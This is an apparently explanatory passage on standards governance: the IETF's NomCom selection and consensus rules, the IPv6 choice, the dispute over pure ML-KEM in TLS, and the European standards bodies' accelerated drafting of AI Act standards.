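Later working groups have rewritten the NomCom's rules several times. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, 2020) sets out the current version, which gives the committee ten voting members. Anyone in the community may nominate anyone, including themselves, but nominees may not campaign. The committee gathers opinions in confidence and sends a single name for each post to the confirming body. That body can reject the name, and the committee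 must then find another, but it can no longer choose from a list. Leaders may serve any number of two-year terms. According to the slides for the IETF's *NomCom 2026–2027*, that committee has 14 posts to fill: seven on the IESG, six on the IAB and one at the trust that holds the IETF's intellectual property.

Any outsider must be able to check the draw. The chair publishes the numbered list of volunteers, and people can challenge names on it. The IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* set the deadline for challenges at three days before the draw. The chair must also say beforehand which random data will decide the result. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) records in full the July 2026 draw, which used the winning numbers of four public lotteries in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia.

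The 2026 chair joined those numbers into a string and put it through a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a large number that looks random. There were 168 volunteers, so the chair divided the result by 168, took the remainder and added one. The remainder was 20, so volunteer 21 got the first seat. For the next seat, the chair changed a counter in the input and divided by 167, and so on. Anyone with the lottery results can repeat the calculation, and nobody could have known those results when the list of volunteers closed.

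A fair draw can still give one employer a majority. Suppose there are 100 volunteers, 30 of them work for one company, and the committee has ten seats. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten people from 100, all equally likely. The chance that the company gets exactly *k* seats is

C(30, *k*) × C(70, 10 − *k*) ÷ C(100, 10),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. For six seats there are 593,775 ways to choose the company's people and 916,895 ways to choose the other four. Multiplying gives about 544 billion committees, or 3.1% of the total. Seven, eight, nine and ten seats add another 0.7%, which brings the chance of a majority to 3.9% after rounding. With one draw a year, that is about once in 26 years.

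Under the current rules, no more than two members may have the same main employer. The chair goes down the list in the order drawn and skips anyone whose employer already has two seats. If the other 70 volunteers all work for different organisations, the cap changes the odds as follows.

| Seats for the company | Chance without a cap | Chance with a cap of two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% |
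| One | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Two | 23.7% | 86.4% |
| Three to five | 58.8% | 0 |
| Six or more | 3.9% | 0 |

Without the cap, the company gets three or more seats in 62.7% of draws. The cap reduces its seats to two in all of those draws, which lowers its average from 3 seats to 1.84, still more than anyone else can expect. The cap also puts the company's staff at a disadvantage as individuals. Each of the 30 has about a 6% chance of serving, compared with nearly 12% for each of the other 70, although the IETF says people take part as individuals and not for their employers.

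The cap changed the committee's membership in July 2026. Four of the first ten names drawn worked for Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, and so did the eleventh. The five had listed their affiliations in several forms, including an Irish and an international subsidiary. The chair counted them as one employer, kept the first two and went on to the thirteenth name to fill the committee.

Six seats make a majority, so getting round the cap takes at least three employers working together. Duke (2023), in *Nominating Committee Eligibility*, calculated that against 300 honest volunteers, a single attacker would need 365 volunteers for an even chance of a majority if there were no cap. With the cap, three conspiring organisations would need 771 between them. That second figure looks too high, because fewer than 600 would be enough if the chair passes over surplus names and keeps drawing, as the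 rules require. Either way, the attackers would need several times as many volunteers as the whole 2026 pool, and Duke expected a sudden surge of unknown volunteers to cause alarm.

Volunteering has become easier, though. The old rule required attendance at three of the last five meetings, which in practice meant three trips of about five days each. In 2020 and 2021 the IETF met online six times in a row, so nobody would have qualified under the old reading of the rule. People can now qualify by logging in to one session at each of three meetings, by having recently chaired a working group or served as its secretary, or by having written two recent IETF documents. Duke accepted that this made attacks easier, but argued that it also brings in more honest volunteers, which makes attacks harder.

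The rules do not define "affiliation" and rely on people to be honest about it, which weakens the cap. A consultant whom a company pays may count as independent, and a member who changes jobs after the draw keeps the seat even if that gives the new employer three seats. The cap also addresses only one kind of imbalance. Knodel (2026), in *Composition and Comportment of the IETF Nominating Committee*, proposed a similar rule to prevent a committee of ten people of the same gender, and would make members declare personal ties to candidates. The IETF has not adopted the proposal.

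### What counts as agreement

The IESG gained the power to decide whether the engineers agreed, but for years the IETF's guidelines were vague about what counted as agreement. The dominant view in a working group was supposed to prevail, but loudness and persistence did not make a view dominant. Under the guidelines, 51% was too little and 99% was more than enough, with no exact threshold in between.

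Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, argued that percentages were the wrong measure of consensus. On this account, the chair of a working group should ask whether the group has understood and answered each objection. Suppose an engineer objects that protocol X is clumsy and protocol Y would be cleaner. The group may agree, but reply that it already has a lot of working code close to X and that an untested design is too risky. If the objector still disagrees, the chair can declare rough consensus anyway, provided the chair judges that the group really weighed the point, and should give the objector a reason. The chair may not dismiss the objection because many people said it was wrong.

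Resnick argues that a proposal with a hundred people for it and five against might not have rough consensus, because the five may have found a flaw that nobody has answered. A proposal with only five supporters and a hundred opponents might have it, if the group has already dealt with all the opponents' objections. So a company gains little by filling a room with its staff. The fear that companies would do this had helped to rule out elections in 1992.

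The same reasoning explains the IETF's habit of humming. The chair asks the supporters of each option to hum, which gives a rough idea of the balance without producing a count that people could mistake for a result. Resnick thought the hum should start a conversation. Asking whether anyone cannot live with an option works better than asking whether everyone is happy with it, which only invites people to state their tastes. Resnick also warned that agreement can be false when tired objectors give up, or when two camps each drop their objections to the other's bad idea and the standard ends up with both.

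This account may not fully describe how the IETF works. Resnick admitted that it changed the older definition, that many current practices did not fit it, and that more and more of the IETF's decisions looked just like votes. A 2013 review of an earlier draft said more bluntly that the draft offered "fundamental enhancements to existing IETF practice" while presenting them as clarifications. The published text is non-binding advice. The community reached consensus on it as a set of principles, which does not show that chairs follow them.

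### Appeals, recall and the rulebook

Since so much depends on a chair's judgement, the IETF needs a way to challenge it. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), which sets out the IETF's basic rules, lets an engineer who thinks a working group has gone wrong appeal to its chair, then to the area director, then to the whole IESG and finally to the IAB. The engineer must appeal within two months of the decision. The IAB can annul the IESG's decision and send the matter back, but it cannot make the decision itself. Under that rule, the IAB could not have replaced the IESG's plan with CLNP in 1992. The Internet Society's trustees hear only complaints that the rules themselves are too weak to protect a fair process.

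The IAB thus took on part of the job that Crocker and Malamud had meant for their Process Board, though it can also rule on technical merit. It also confirms the IESG's members, so it is not a fully detached judge.

The IESG's 2025 statement on appeals tightened the rules for filing them. An appeal must be in English, sent as text in an email, and name a specific decision, the grounds for the appeal and the remedy sought. If it contains a legal claim, the IESG will not process any of it and refers the person to the administrative company. The IESG must publicly record any refusal, and people can appeal the refusal too. The rule on legal claims keeps engineers from ruling on law, which they are not trained to do, but it also lets the IESG turn away a technical complaint about its own decision because of one legal sentence.

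The IETF can remove a person from office by recall. This now requires a petition with 20 signatures from people eligible for the NomCom, no more than two from any one employer, and a vote of three quarters of a committee selected in the same way as the NomCom. In 1992 the required vote was two thirds. The Internet Society's president appoints the committee's chair but may not judge the merits of the petition.

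The IETF is now rewriting Bradner's rules, with Bradner as one of the editors. The charter of the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* group allows only "narrow updates", and participants disagree about what counts as narrow. Under the old text, working groups had to resolve disagreements by open review and discussion. In June 2026 the cryptographer D. J. Bernstein protested that a new draft required open discussion only "where appropriate". Eliot Lear, another participant, replied that the phrase came from Bradner's 1996 rules, which Bernstein denied. Bernstein had already accused the IESG of posting a "mangled" version of an earlier appeal.

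A more basic gap is that no revision has stated who determines whether the IETF as a whole has reached consensus. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) calls the IESG the IETF's standards approval board, the role the IAB conceded in Washington. When reviewers asked who determines consensus, the editors' slides for the July 2026 meeting, *2026bis update*, described the answer as "implied but not stated". The slides name the IESG as the implied answer and list the question among those deferred.

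## Did practitioner consensus lead to better results?

The IETF's first big decision under its new rules was choosing a successor to IPv4, the issue that had started the revolt. It missed its November 1992 target, and late in 1993 it set up a temporary area for the job, directed by Scott Bradner of Harvard and Allison Mankin of the Information Sciences Institute. They recommended a protocol in July 1994, two years after the IAB had tried to settle the matter at a two-day meeting.

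### The open contest

In December 1993 the directors invited anyone with a stake in the Internet to write down what the new protocol should do. About twenty papers arrived, including some from the cable television, mobile phone and electric power industries, whose staff rarely came to IETF meetings. Craig Partridge and Frank Kastenholz wrote the criteria. The protocol had to support at least a trillion computers on a billion networks, carry multicast, and let the Internet switch over gradually. Its specifications had to be free to copy.

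Bradner and Mankin (1995) reported in *The Recommendation for the IP Next Generation Protocol* that a panel of engineers had reviewed three finalists, all with serious faults. Robert Ullmann designed CATNIP to unite IP, CLNP and the protocol of Novell's office networks. Reviewers admired the idea but found too little detail to build from. TUBA was Ross Callon's plan to run the Internet's existing software over CLNP. Reviewers valued the routers that already carried CLNP but doubted that many ordinary computers supported it. They also disliked parts of the packet format, including the awkward data fields that the IAB had acknowledged in 1992.

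The third finalist, SIPP (Simple Internet Protocol Plus), was Steve Deering's design, which had by then absorbed two of the 1992 rivals, IPAE and PIP. Reviewers liked it best, but they thought its plan for moving from IPv4 would fail, and most thought its 64-bit addresses were too short.

The SIPP group answered the second complaint by doubling the length of its addresses. *Simple Internet Protocol Plus (SIPP) Specification (128-bit address version)* (Deering, 1994), which describes the new version, is dated 18 July 1994. Bradner and Mankin recommended SIPP at the IETF's Toronto meeting on 25 July, according to *IP Next Generation Overview* (Hinden, 1995). The IESG approved the choice that November, and the protocol became IPv6. So the IETF picked a specification whose final form was a week old. Engineers had running code for SIPP, but it used the shorter addresses.

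IPv6 improved on CLNP, the protocol the IAB had picked. Its packets start with 40 bytes of control information, compared with more than 50 for CLNP with full-length addresses. Its design included multicast from the start, and the IETF controlled the text of the standard. But IPv6 was closer to CLNP than the 1992 dispute would suggest. Deering had complained that CLNP's addresses, at up to 160 bits, were too long, and IPv6's are 128 bits. He had also said that a big upheaval should bring more than longer addresses, but they were the main change IPv6 made.

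The two years of argument did little harm to the supply of addresses. By 1994 engineers expected IPv4 addresses to last until some time between 2005 and 2011, partly thanks to CIDR. The central pool ran out in February 2011.

### Thirty years of slow adoption

The IETF published the IPv6 specification in December 1995, and about thirty years later adoption was still below half. In 2025, close to half of Google's users connected over IPv6, with the highest figures at weekends, when fewer people are on office networks. APNIC, the registry that hands out addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, estimates that around two fifths of users worldwide can use IPv6. Both figures count users, and the share of traffic can differ.

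The main reason is that a computer with only IPv6 cannot talk to a computer with only IPv4 unless something translates between them. A network that adopted IPv6 in 2000 had to keep running IPv4 as well, so it paid for both and could reach almost nothing new. Each network did better by waiting for the others.

Operators also found ways to stretch IPv4. Network address translation (NAT) lets a household or office share one public address. Paul Francis, who helped design SIPP, co-wrote the first IETF document on NAT in May 1994, two months before the IETF chose SIPP. Later, networks began to buy and sell old IPv4 addresses for tens of dollars each. The first companies with good reason to adopt IPv6 were those that needed a huge number of addresses at once. The Indian mobile operator Jio signed up 100 million customers within months of its launch in 2016. It could not have found an IPv4 address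 for each of them, and it built its network around IPv6.

None of this shows that the IAB's proposal should have been adopted. An IPv4-only computer cannot read a CLNP packet either, so early adopters of TUBA would also have had to run two protocols, and NAT would have been just as tempting. CLNP's head start was mostly in routers, and programs that stored addresses in 32 bits would still have needed changing.

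The best argument for the IAB is that a small network is easier to move than a large one, and the Internet grew from about one million computers in mid-1992 to about three million two years later. If the IETF had agreed on CLNP in the summer of 1992, some of the change might have happened before the web took off. But vendors at the time expected to need three or four years to respond to any new protocol, which would have brought them to 1995 or 1996. A two-year head start seems unlikely to have made up for the lack of any reason to switch.

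### Did the IETF rig the contest against CLNP?

John Day charges that after Kobe the IETF wrote its rules so that the answer had to be "anything but CLNP". Some of the record fits this charge. Partridge, who led the attack on CLNP in July 1992, co-wrote the criteria. One criterion required free specifications, but ISO sold its standards. Bradner and Mankin also reported an overwhelming feeling that the IETF must own the standards its future depended on, which put any ISO protocol at a disadvantage.

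But Callon sat on the review panel alongside Deering and Ullmann, so all three finalists had an advocate there. Bradner and Mankin had said publicly that the IETF could copy CLNP and change the copy, much as the IAB had proposed. TUBA's own supporters disagreed about this, some insisting that the IETF was free to modify the text and others that only ISO could. The sides had also mixed by then. In *SIPP IPng White Paper*, Hinden (1994) thanked Christian Huitema, who had been on the IAB when it chose CLNP, as a contributor to SIPP.

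Nobody appears to have directed this result. The IETF did openly rule out a protocol under ISO's control. After that, CLNP had lost its main attraction, which was compatibility with the equipment already installed. Noel Chiappa had warned of this in 1992, before any of the rules existed.

### Froomkin's defence, and who takes part

If results can't settle whether the IETF deserves its authority, its defenders have to rely on its procedure. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, made the most ambitious case for that procedure in *Habermas@discourse.net* (2003). The philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. Everyone able to take part must be free to join, question any claim and make their own, and nobody may use pressure in place of reasons. Critics called this utopian because hardly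 any real institution comes close.

Froomkin argued that the IETF comes close to being a community that governs itself by argument. Anyone can join a mailing list, read every draft for free and object to anything in it, and the group is supposed to answer objections with reasons. Froomkin gave particular weight to what happened after Kobe, when the participants debated their own procedures and rewrote them, as such a community should be able to do.

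Froomkin accepted that people need English, technical training and spare time to take part. The phrase "everyone it affects" is a harder problem. IPv6 affects nearly everybody who uses the Internet, and almost none of them could follow the discussion. Froomkin's case is much stronger if the people who matter are the engineers who have to implement the standard.

Even engineers usually need an employer to pay for them to take part fully. The mailing lists are free and people can attend meetings online, but getting to know the other regulars means travelling to three week-long meetings a year. The employers who pay for this have a stake in the outcome, and one large firm can supply a good share of the participants, as the Huawei names in the 2026 NomCom draw showed.

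The community has become more varied, at least by geography. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin et al., 2021) found that about three quarters of the people writing RFCs, the IETF's numbered series of documents, were based in North America in 2001, and fewer than half in 2020. Most of the shift was towards Europe, however, so RFC authors are still far from a representative sample of the world's Internet users.

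Corinne Cath, an anthropologist who did fieldwork at the IETF, argued in *Loud Men Talking Loudly* (2023) that its abrasive style of argument also drives away people whom the rules would admit. Fieldwork like this cannot establish how many people leave. But the style she describes is hard to reconcile with Habermas's condition, because someone who stays silent to avoid a row has not agreed. If Day is right that agreement came easily only while the members were so alike, a more varied IETF will depend more on the chairs who declare that consensus exists.

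### A fight over one lock or two

Since April 2025 the IETF has been arguing over such a declaration about TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. When a browser connects to a site, the two first agree on a secret key, and for years they have used elliptic-curve cryptography to do so. A large quantum computer could break this method, and a spy can record traffic today to decrypt later. The replacement is ML-KEM, which uses a different kind of mathematics (lattices) and which NIST, the US standards agency, standardised in August 2024.

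ML-KEM is new, so many engineers want a hybrid that combines it with an elliptic curve, so that an attacker has to break both. Others want the option of using ML-KEM alone, which some government purchasing rules require.

On 1 April 2025 the chairs of the TLS working group asked whether the group should adopt a draft for ML-KEM alone. Two weeks and about 40 messages later, they declared that the group had agreed to adopt it. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein complained the same day and has been appealing the decision since.

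| Date | Who ruled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Area director | Refused to process the complaint because of its copyright wording |
| 1 October 2025 | IESG | Denied the appeal without considering whether consensus existed |
| 31 October 2025 | IESG | Asked the area director to answer that question |
| November 2025 | Area director | Upheld the chairs |
| 8 January 2026 | IAB | Found no breach of process and took no action |
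| 30 June 2026 | IAB | Denied the appeal, but found the area director's first account inaccurate |

The early disputes were procedural. Everyone who contributes to the IETF gives it the right to publish and modify the contribution, and Bernstein's complaint included a passage refusing this. The area director, Paul Wouters, would not proceed until Bernstein clarified the point. In its ruling, *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG backed Wouters and rejected Bernstein's demand that area directors discuss appeals only in public. It read the rules as requiring public decisions and public reasons, but allowing members to talk in private so that they can speak frankly and change their minds.

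This rule and the one about copyright are both reasonable, but they meant that for more than six months nobody above the chairs formally reviewed whether the group had agreed. When the IESG (2025) called for an answer, it sent the question to Wouters, who had stayed out of its deliberations on the appeal because the complaint was partly about him. He had also argued the substance with Bernstein in April.

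Wouters counted 23 people for adoption, 6 against and one ambivalent (IETF mailing-list archive, 2025). Bernstein's fellow objectors included Rich Salz, who is now co-editing the IETF's new rulebook. They argued that keeping an elliptic-curve half as a failsafe adds almost no overhead and that outsiders would read an RFC as approval. Wouters replied that nobody knew of a basic flaw in ML-KEM, that hybrids added some complexity of their own, and that the elliptic-curve half would become useless once quantum computers arrived. Wouters also pointed out that the draft marked ML-KEM alone as "not recommended", and that without an RFC the IETF had no effective way to publish that advice. Wouters concluded that the objections seemed to rest on "personal opinions of risk and trust".

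Pete Resnick's account of rough consensus requires a chair to check that the group has answered each objection, and Wouters did more of this than a vote would require. But the central objection remained. The objectors wanted protection against a flaw that nobody had found yet, so pointing out that nobody had found one did not answer them. How much to give up for that protection is a judgement about risk. Once reasons could not settle it, the 23 names counted for more than Resnick's account says they should.

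Both sides could quote the IAB's June ruling in their favor until the IAB issued a clarification, which Wouters (2026) passed on in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*. The IAB had found that Wouters's first description of the call did not match the record and that a more precise one followed. It had not found that consensus was absent or that he had acted in bad faith.

### "Roughly 7/10"

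Adopting a draft only commits a group to work on it. Before publication, the chairs hold a last call, a final request for comments, and this draft needed three. After the first, in November 2025, the chairs found no consensus to publish the text as it stood. According to their summary in IETF's *WG Last Call*, the largest number of participants wanted to publish it unchanged, but a significant number wanted changes and a small, vocal number did not want it published at all. After the second last call, the chairs told the author which points to address.

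The third ran from 24 June to 8 July 2026, and on 19 July the chairs declared rough consensus. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, reports that the chairs had put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. Within hours of the declaration, Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked for the numbers and the method. Joseph Salowey, one of the chairs, replied that the mail was public, that no threshold defines rough consensus, and that the chairs would release no further analysis.

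Ivezic, a security consultant, thought the working group had reached a defensible answer but blamed the chairs for the counting, saying they should have explained the fraction they published. That seems right. A chair may reasonably give less weight to people who turn up only to be counted, but outsiders cannot check the weighting without knowing who was in the expert group.

One participant in the thread *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* wrote that both sides had tried to stack the vote. In the cr.yp.to blog post *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026), Bernstein names six employees of the US National Security Agency (NSA) who supported the draft in the latest round, and argues that people who work for defence contractors hold most seats on the IESG and the IAB, which would hear any appeal. Bernstein's list of contractors includes Google, Comcast and Cisco, so it is better evidence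 that a few large employers supply the IETF's leaders than that anyone was following orders. The last resort is a complaint to the Internet Society's trustees, one of whom, Russ Housley, is among the 23 people on Wouters's list in favour of adoption.

Viktor Dukhovni, another supporter of adoption, argued that the draft only tells people how to use ML-KEM alone if they choose to. Dukhovni (2026) pointed out that the RFC would be informational, outside the IETF's standards track. Critics such as the cryptographer Tanja Lange replied that readers will take any RFC as an endorsement. Buyers sometimes turn a voluntary document into a requirement, and Ivezic, who supported publication, also thought that procurement officers tend to see "RFC" and stop reading.

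The objectors changed the outcome. The chairs defined the "not recommended" mark to mean that the IETF has made no statement on whether the method is suitable. They also added a warning about weak random numbers after Jacob Appelbaum raised the point. One earlier critic, Muhammad Usama Sardar, said the revised draft had resolved his technical objections. The hybrid got a higher status than ML-KEM alone, and *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski and Stebila, 2026) set it out on the standards track in August. Kwiatkowski had also supported adopting the draft on ML-KEM alone, whose IETF-wide last call closed on 13 August.

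In early December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. According to *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), by the security consultancy Latacora, this probably means better attacks on common elliptic curves, including the one in the most widely used hybrid. Latacora also discusses a new lattice result by Anthropic, which speeds up attacks only on problems much larger than the ones ML-KEM uses. If Latacora is right about the curves, a hybrid may soon be no more secure than ML-KEM alone, which would weaken the objectors' case for the elliptic-curve half. The lattice result helps their case a little, because it shows that researchers are still making unexpected discoveries about the mathematics behind ML-KEM. A hybrid stays secure as long as either half does, so following the objectors' advice would have had little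 downside whichever half fails first.

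## What happened when Europe's standards bodies tried to speed up their AI standards?

The IETF publishes a document first, and a buyer or a law may adopt it later. The European Union started with the law for AI. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and places heavy duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or supports the police. It states those duties in general terms and leaves most of the detail to standards. Article 17, for example, requires a provider to have a quality management system, with documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

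Since 1985, the EU has regulated products by setting essential requirements in law and asking a recognised standards body to work out how to meet them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained this in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, and it amended the request in 2025. Both are private organisations, and CENELEC specialises in electrical engineering. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. Their joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021, drafts the standards in five working groups of experts.

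A working group first agrees on a draft. The draft then goes to Enquiry, a consultation of about three months in which anyone can comment through a national body and the national bodies vote. The group revises the text, and the national bodies vote again in a Formal Vote. The Commission then checks the standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

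A company may ignore the standard and show compliance another way, but it must then make the whole case itself. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that following harmonised standards can in practice be the only way to show compliance. The Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for which Google, Microsoft and AWS already hold certificates, as a substitute. It found "foundational differences" between the concepts of risk in the ISO standard and the Act. Broadly, the ISO standard deals with risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights.

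### Private drafting, public law

A standard on bias in hiring software raises more moral questions than a standard for plugs, because it has to settle which groups a company must test for and what difference in error rates is too large. Anjinho pointed out that the AI standards would require such "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The political scientists Hennessy and Mügge describe a dilemma for the EU, which has strong reasons to delegate detailed rules to private experts but also needs to keep control of those rules because they are so politically charged.

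The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards in two cases. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over crushed rock under a building, the Court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law even though a private body had written it, and stressed that the Commission had to subject that body's work to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits asked for free copies of harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Court ruled that the public interest in seeing the law outweighed the reasons for refusing them.

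Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks corporate lobbying, argued more broadly that if these standards are law, the rule of law should also apply to the process of writing them, and the public should know who takes part. It raised this with the Commission before the October conflict. In its question, printed in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it complained of unpublished minutes, the lack of a participant list and extensive confidentiality rules. The Commission replied that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced "or the way in which they produce it". Anjinho found that hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings.

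In its 2026 reply, the Commission accepted a duty to monitor the process but argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It reasoned that a standard has no legal effect before then, so the Court's ruling on access does not cover drafts or minutes. This reading is plausible, but it means the public gains the right to see the text only when the text is hardest to change. Anjinho noted in the European Ombudsman's letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court has not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

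### The October measures

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but by the autumn of 2025 JTC 21 had not sent any of the standards the Commission had requested to Enquiry. The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all the two bodies' projects and include a delegate from every national body, intervened twice. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce for the committee, reported both decisions. On 30 September the boards put on hold any new AI projects that did not serve the Commission's request, and between 14 and 16 October they went much further.

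The standards bodies' boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments". The boards also decided that a draft that passed its Enquiry vote could be published without a Formal Vote, in which case the committee would address comments in the next version of the standard.

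On 23 October the leaders of several of the projects wrote to CEN and CENELEC, asking them to restore the usual consensus-building and objecting that handpicked experts would finish the drafts (MLex, *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, 2025). They said this broke the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. CEN and CENELEC answered the same day that the departure from the usual process was "exceptional" (MLex, *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say*, 2025).

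The boards defended their decision in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They called the package "exceptional and temporary", said they had consulted institutional partners and the groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, and promised that every draft would still go through a public Enquiry. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, so even the accelerated timetable would have missed the August date.

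The protesters had a good case that skipping the Formal Vote broke the rules. When the Ombudsman asked CEN and CENELEC for their procedures, they quoted an internal regulation under which a European standard requires a public enquiry "followed by a Formal Vote". It is less clear whether the boards had the power to waive that rule. The drafting group is easier to defend than skipping the vote. Steve Crocker and Carl Malamud, who drafted the IETF's reform plan in 1992, thought that small closed teams were useful as long as an open group judged their work against written criteria. JTC 21's working groups would have had the chance to comment on the drafting group's work, which is a weaker check than judging it. Skipping the Formal Vote does more damage because national bodies lose the chance to check whether anyone has answered their objections.

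The committee's chair then worked with the project leaders and the heads of the working groups to plan how to apply the measures while taking the experts' concerns into account. In November about 200 people registered for JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen. There the Commission's officials backed the boards and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's newsletter of December 2025. They also said that the Commission would check every requested standard before its Enquiry. The public would therefore see a draft only after the Commission had decided whether it was likely to qualify.

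### A unanimous draft fails its vote

The quality management draft, prEN 18286, was the first to reach Enquiry ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Its working group had agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October, the day the boards began their meeting, so it was almost certainly not one of the six delayed drafts. The boards also announced its Enquiry separately. What happened to it next is not evidence of how good the drafting group's work was.

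A draft has to clear two thresholds in these votes. One counts the national bodies in favour, so Malta weighs as much as Germany, and the other weights the votes by population. Türkiye, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Spain have about two thirds of the people in the 34 member countries but six of the 34 votes. Using both thresholds prevents many small countries from outvoting most of Europe's people, and a few large countries from outvoting most of the others. Every member, including those that voted against, must adopt an approved draft unaltered as a national standard.

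The Enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the draft missed both thresholds. Neither a few large countries nor a bloc of small ones could easily have caused that result alone. The national bodies submitted 1,288 comments on the draft's roughly 55 pages, more than 20 per page.

The project leaders had defended the working groups' consensus in October, but the national bodies would not accept this text even though its working group had reached complete consensus. The experts in the group had the time and knowledge to draft. The national bodies also had to consider the firms, regulators and others at home who would live with the standard, so agreement among the drafters didn't replace agreement among everyone who had a vote.

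The failure also meant that the draft still needed a Formal Vote. If it had passed in January, the October measures would have allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish it as it stood and leave the comments for the next version. Instead, the project editor proposed an answer to each comment, and anyone who disagreed could ask the group to reconsider. The group set aside five days in London in early March to go through those requests. This process resembles the IETF's rule that a group must answer objections, although in Europe a vote follows the answers.

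The stated scope changed from organisations that provide AI systems in general, in the October draft, to primarily those that put high-risk systems on the market or into service, in the later version. The Formal Vote closed on 11 June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and this time the text passed. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July and published it soon afterwards. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* makes the large claim that "This standard changes everything", though EN 18286 is a single quality management standard.

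The Commission then cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the legal effect to 14 October 2026, exactly a year after the working group agreed on the standard's first version. A provider that follows the standard is now presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers, mainly Article 17. The provider still needs to show by other means that it manages risk, bias and security as the Act requires.

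### What became of the late drafts

The drafting group's record is much harder to assess because the boards' announcement did not name the six drafts, and the committee's newsletters for December 2025 and February 2026 do not credit any finished text to the group. The newsletters describe editors and working groups going through comments as usual, but faster. The February issue says that work had "accelerated significantly" since December. This may be partly because a new calendar, presented in Copenhagen, set strict time limits for dealing with comments.

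The most consequential unfinished standard is prEN 18228, on risk management. It sets out how a company should identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and how it should decide whether its precautions reduce those risks to an acceptable level. The second is the kind of judgement that worries critics of private rule-making. In late 2025 the working group reviewed more than 400 requests to reconsider how it had handled earlier comments. It finished the draft in December and sent it to the Commission.

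DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from Germany's national standards body, lists 11 September to 11 November 2026 as the period for public comment on the draft. The consultation opened about nine months after the working group finished the draft. Some of that time presumably went on the Commission's check and on approval of a revised scope, which was still under way in February. Faster drafting could not have shortened those steps. Because the German consultation ended in mid-November, the draft also has little chance of becoming a published standard by the end of 2026, the boards' target.

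Other drafts moved at different speeds. The two on trustworthiness, which cover topics such as human oversight and accuracy, had gone through their working group by the end of January. The drafts on bias and on datasets still needed work after a three-day workshop in Delft, and the group hoped to send them to the Commission by mid-June. The Commission had asked for several improvements to the cybersecurity draft, which led to a comprehensive rewrite.

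These delays had several causes, and a vote at the end of the process explains few of them. The December newsletter asked for "more contributions" on datasets. If the Commission was right that the committee lacked technical expertise, a group of people already active in the committee could not add any. It could only save them some meetings and arguments. Speeding up also meant postponing work, as when the risk management group earlier set aside material for a catalogue of risks to finish the main standard sooner, planning to return to it in 2026.

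On 19 November 2025, five weeks after the boards' decision, the Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the preamble to the amending regulation (on EUR-Lex) cites "the delayed preparation of standards". The original timetable ended in August 2027. The Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

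### Who is in the room

CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. This claim is harder to judge because no list of participants has been published. The bodies' code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else took part, or those people's employers, without consent, unless the official minutes already do so. Another rule keeps working documents inside the organisation.

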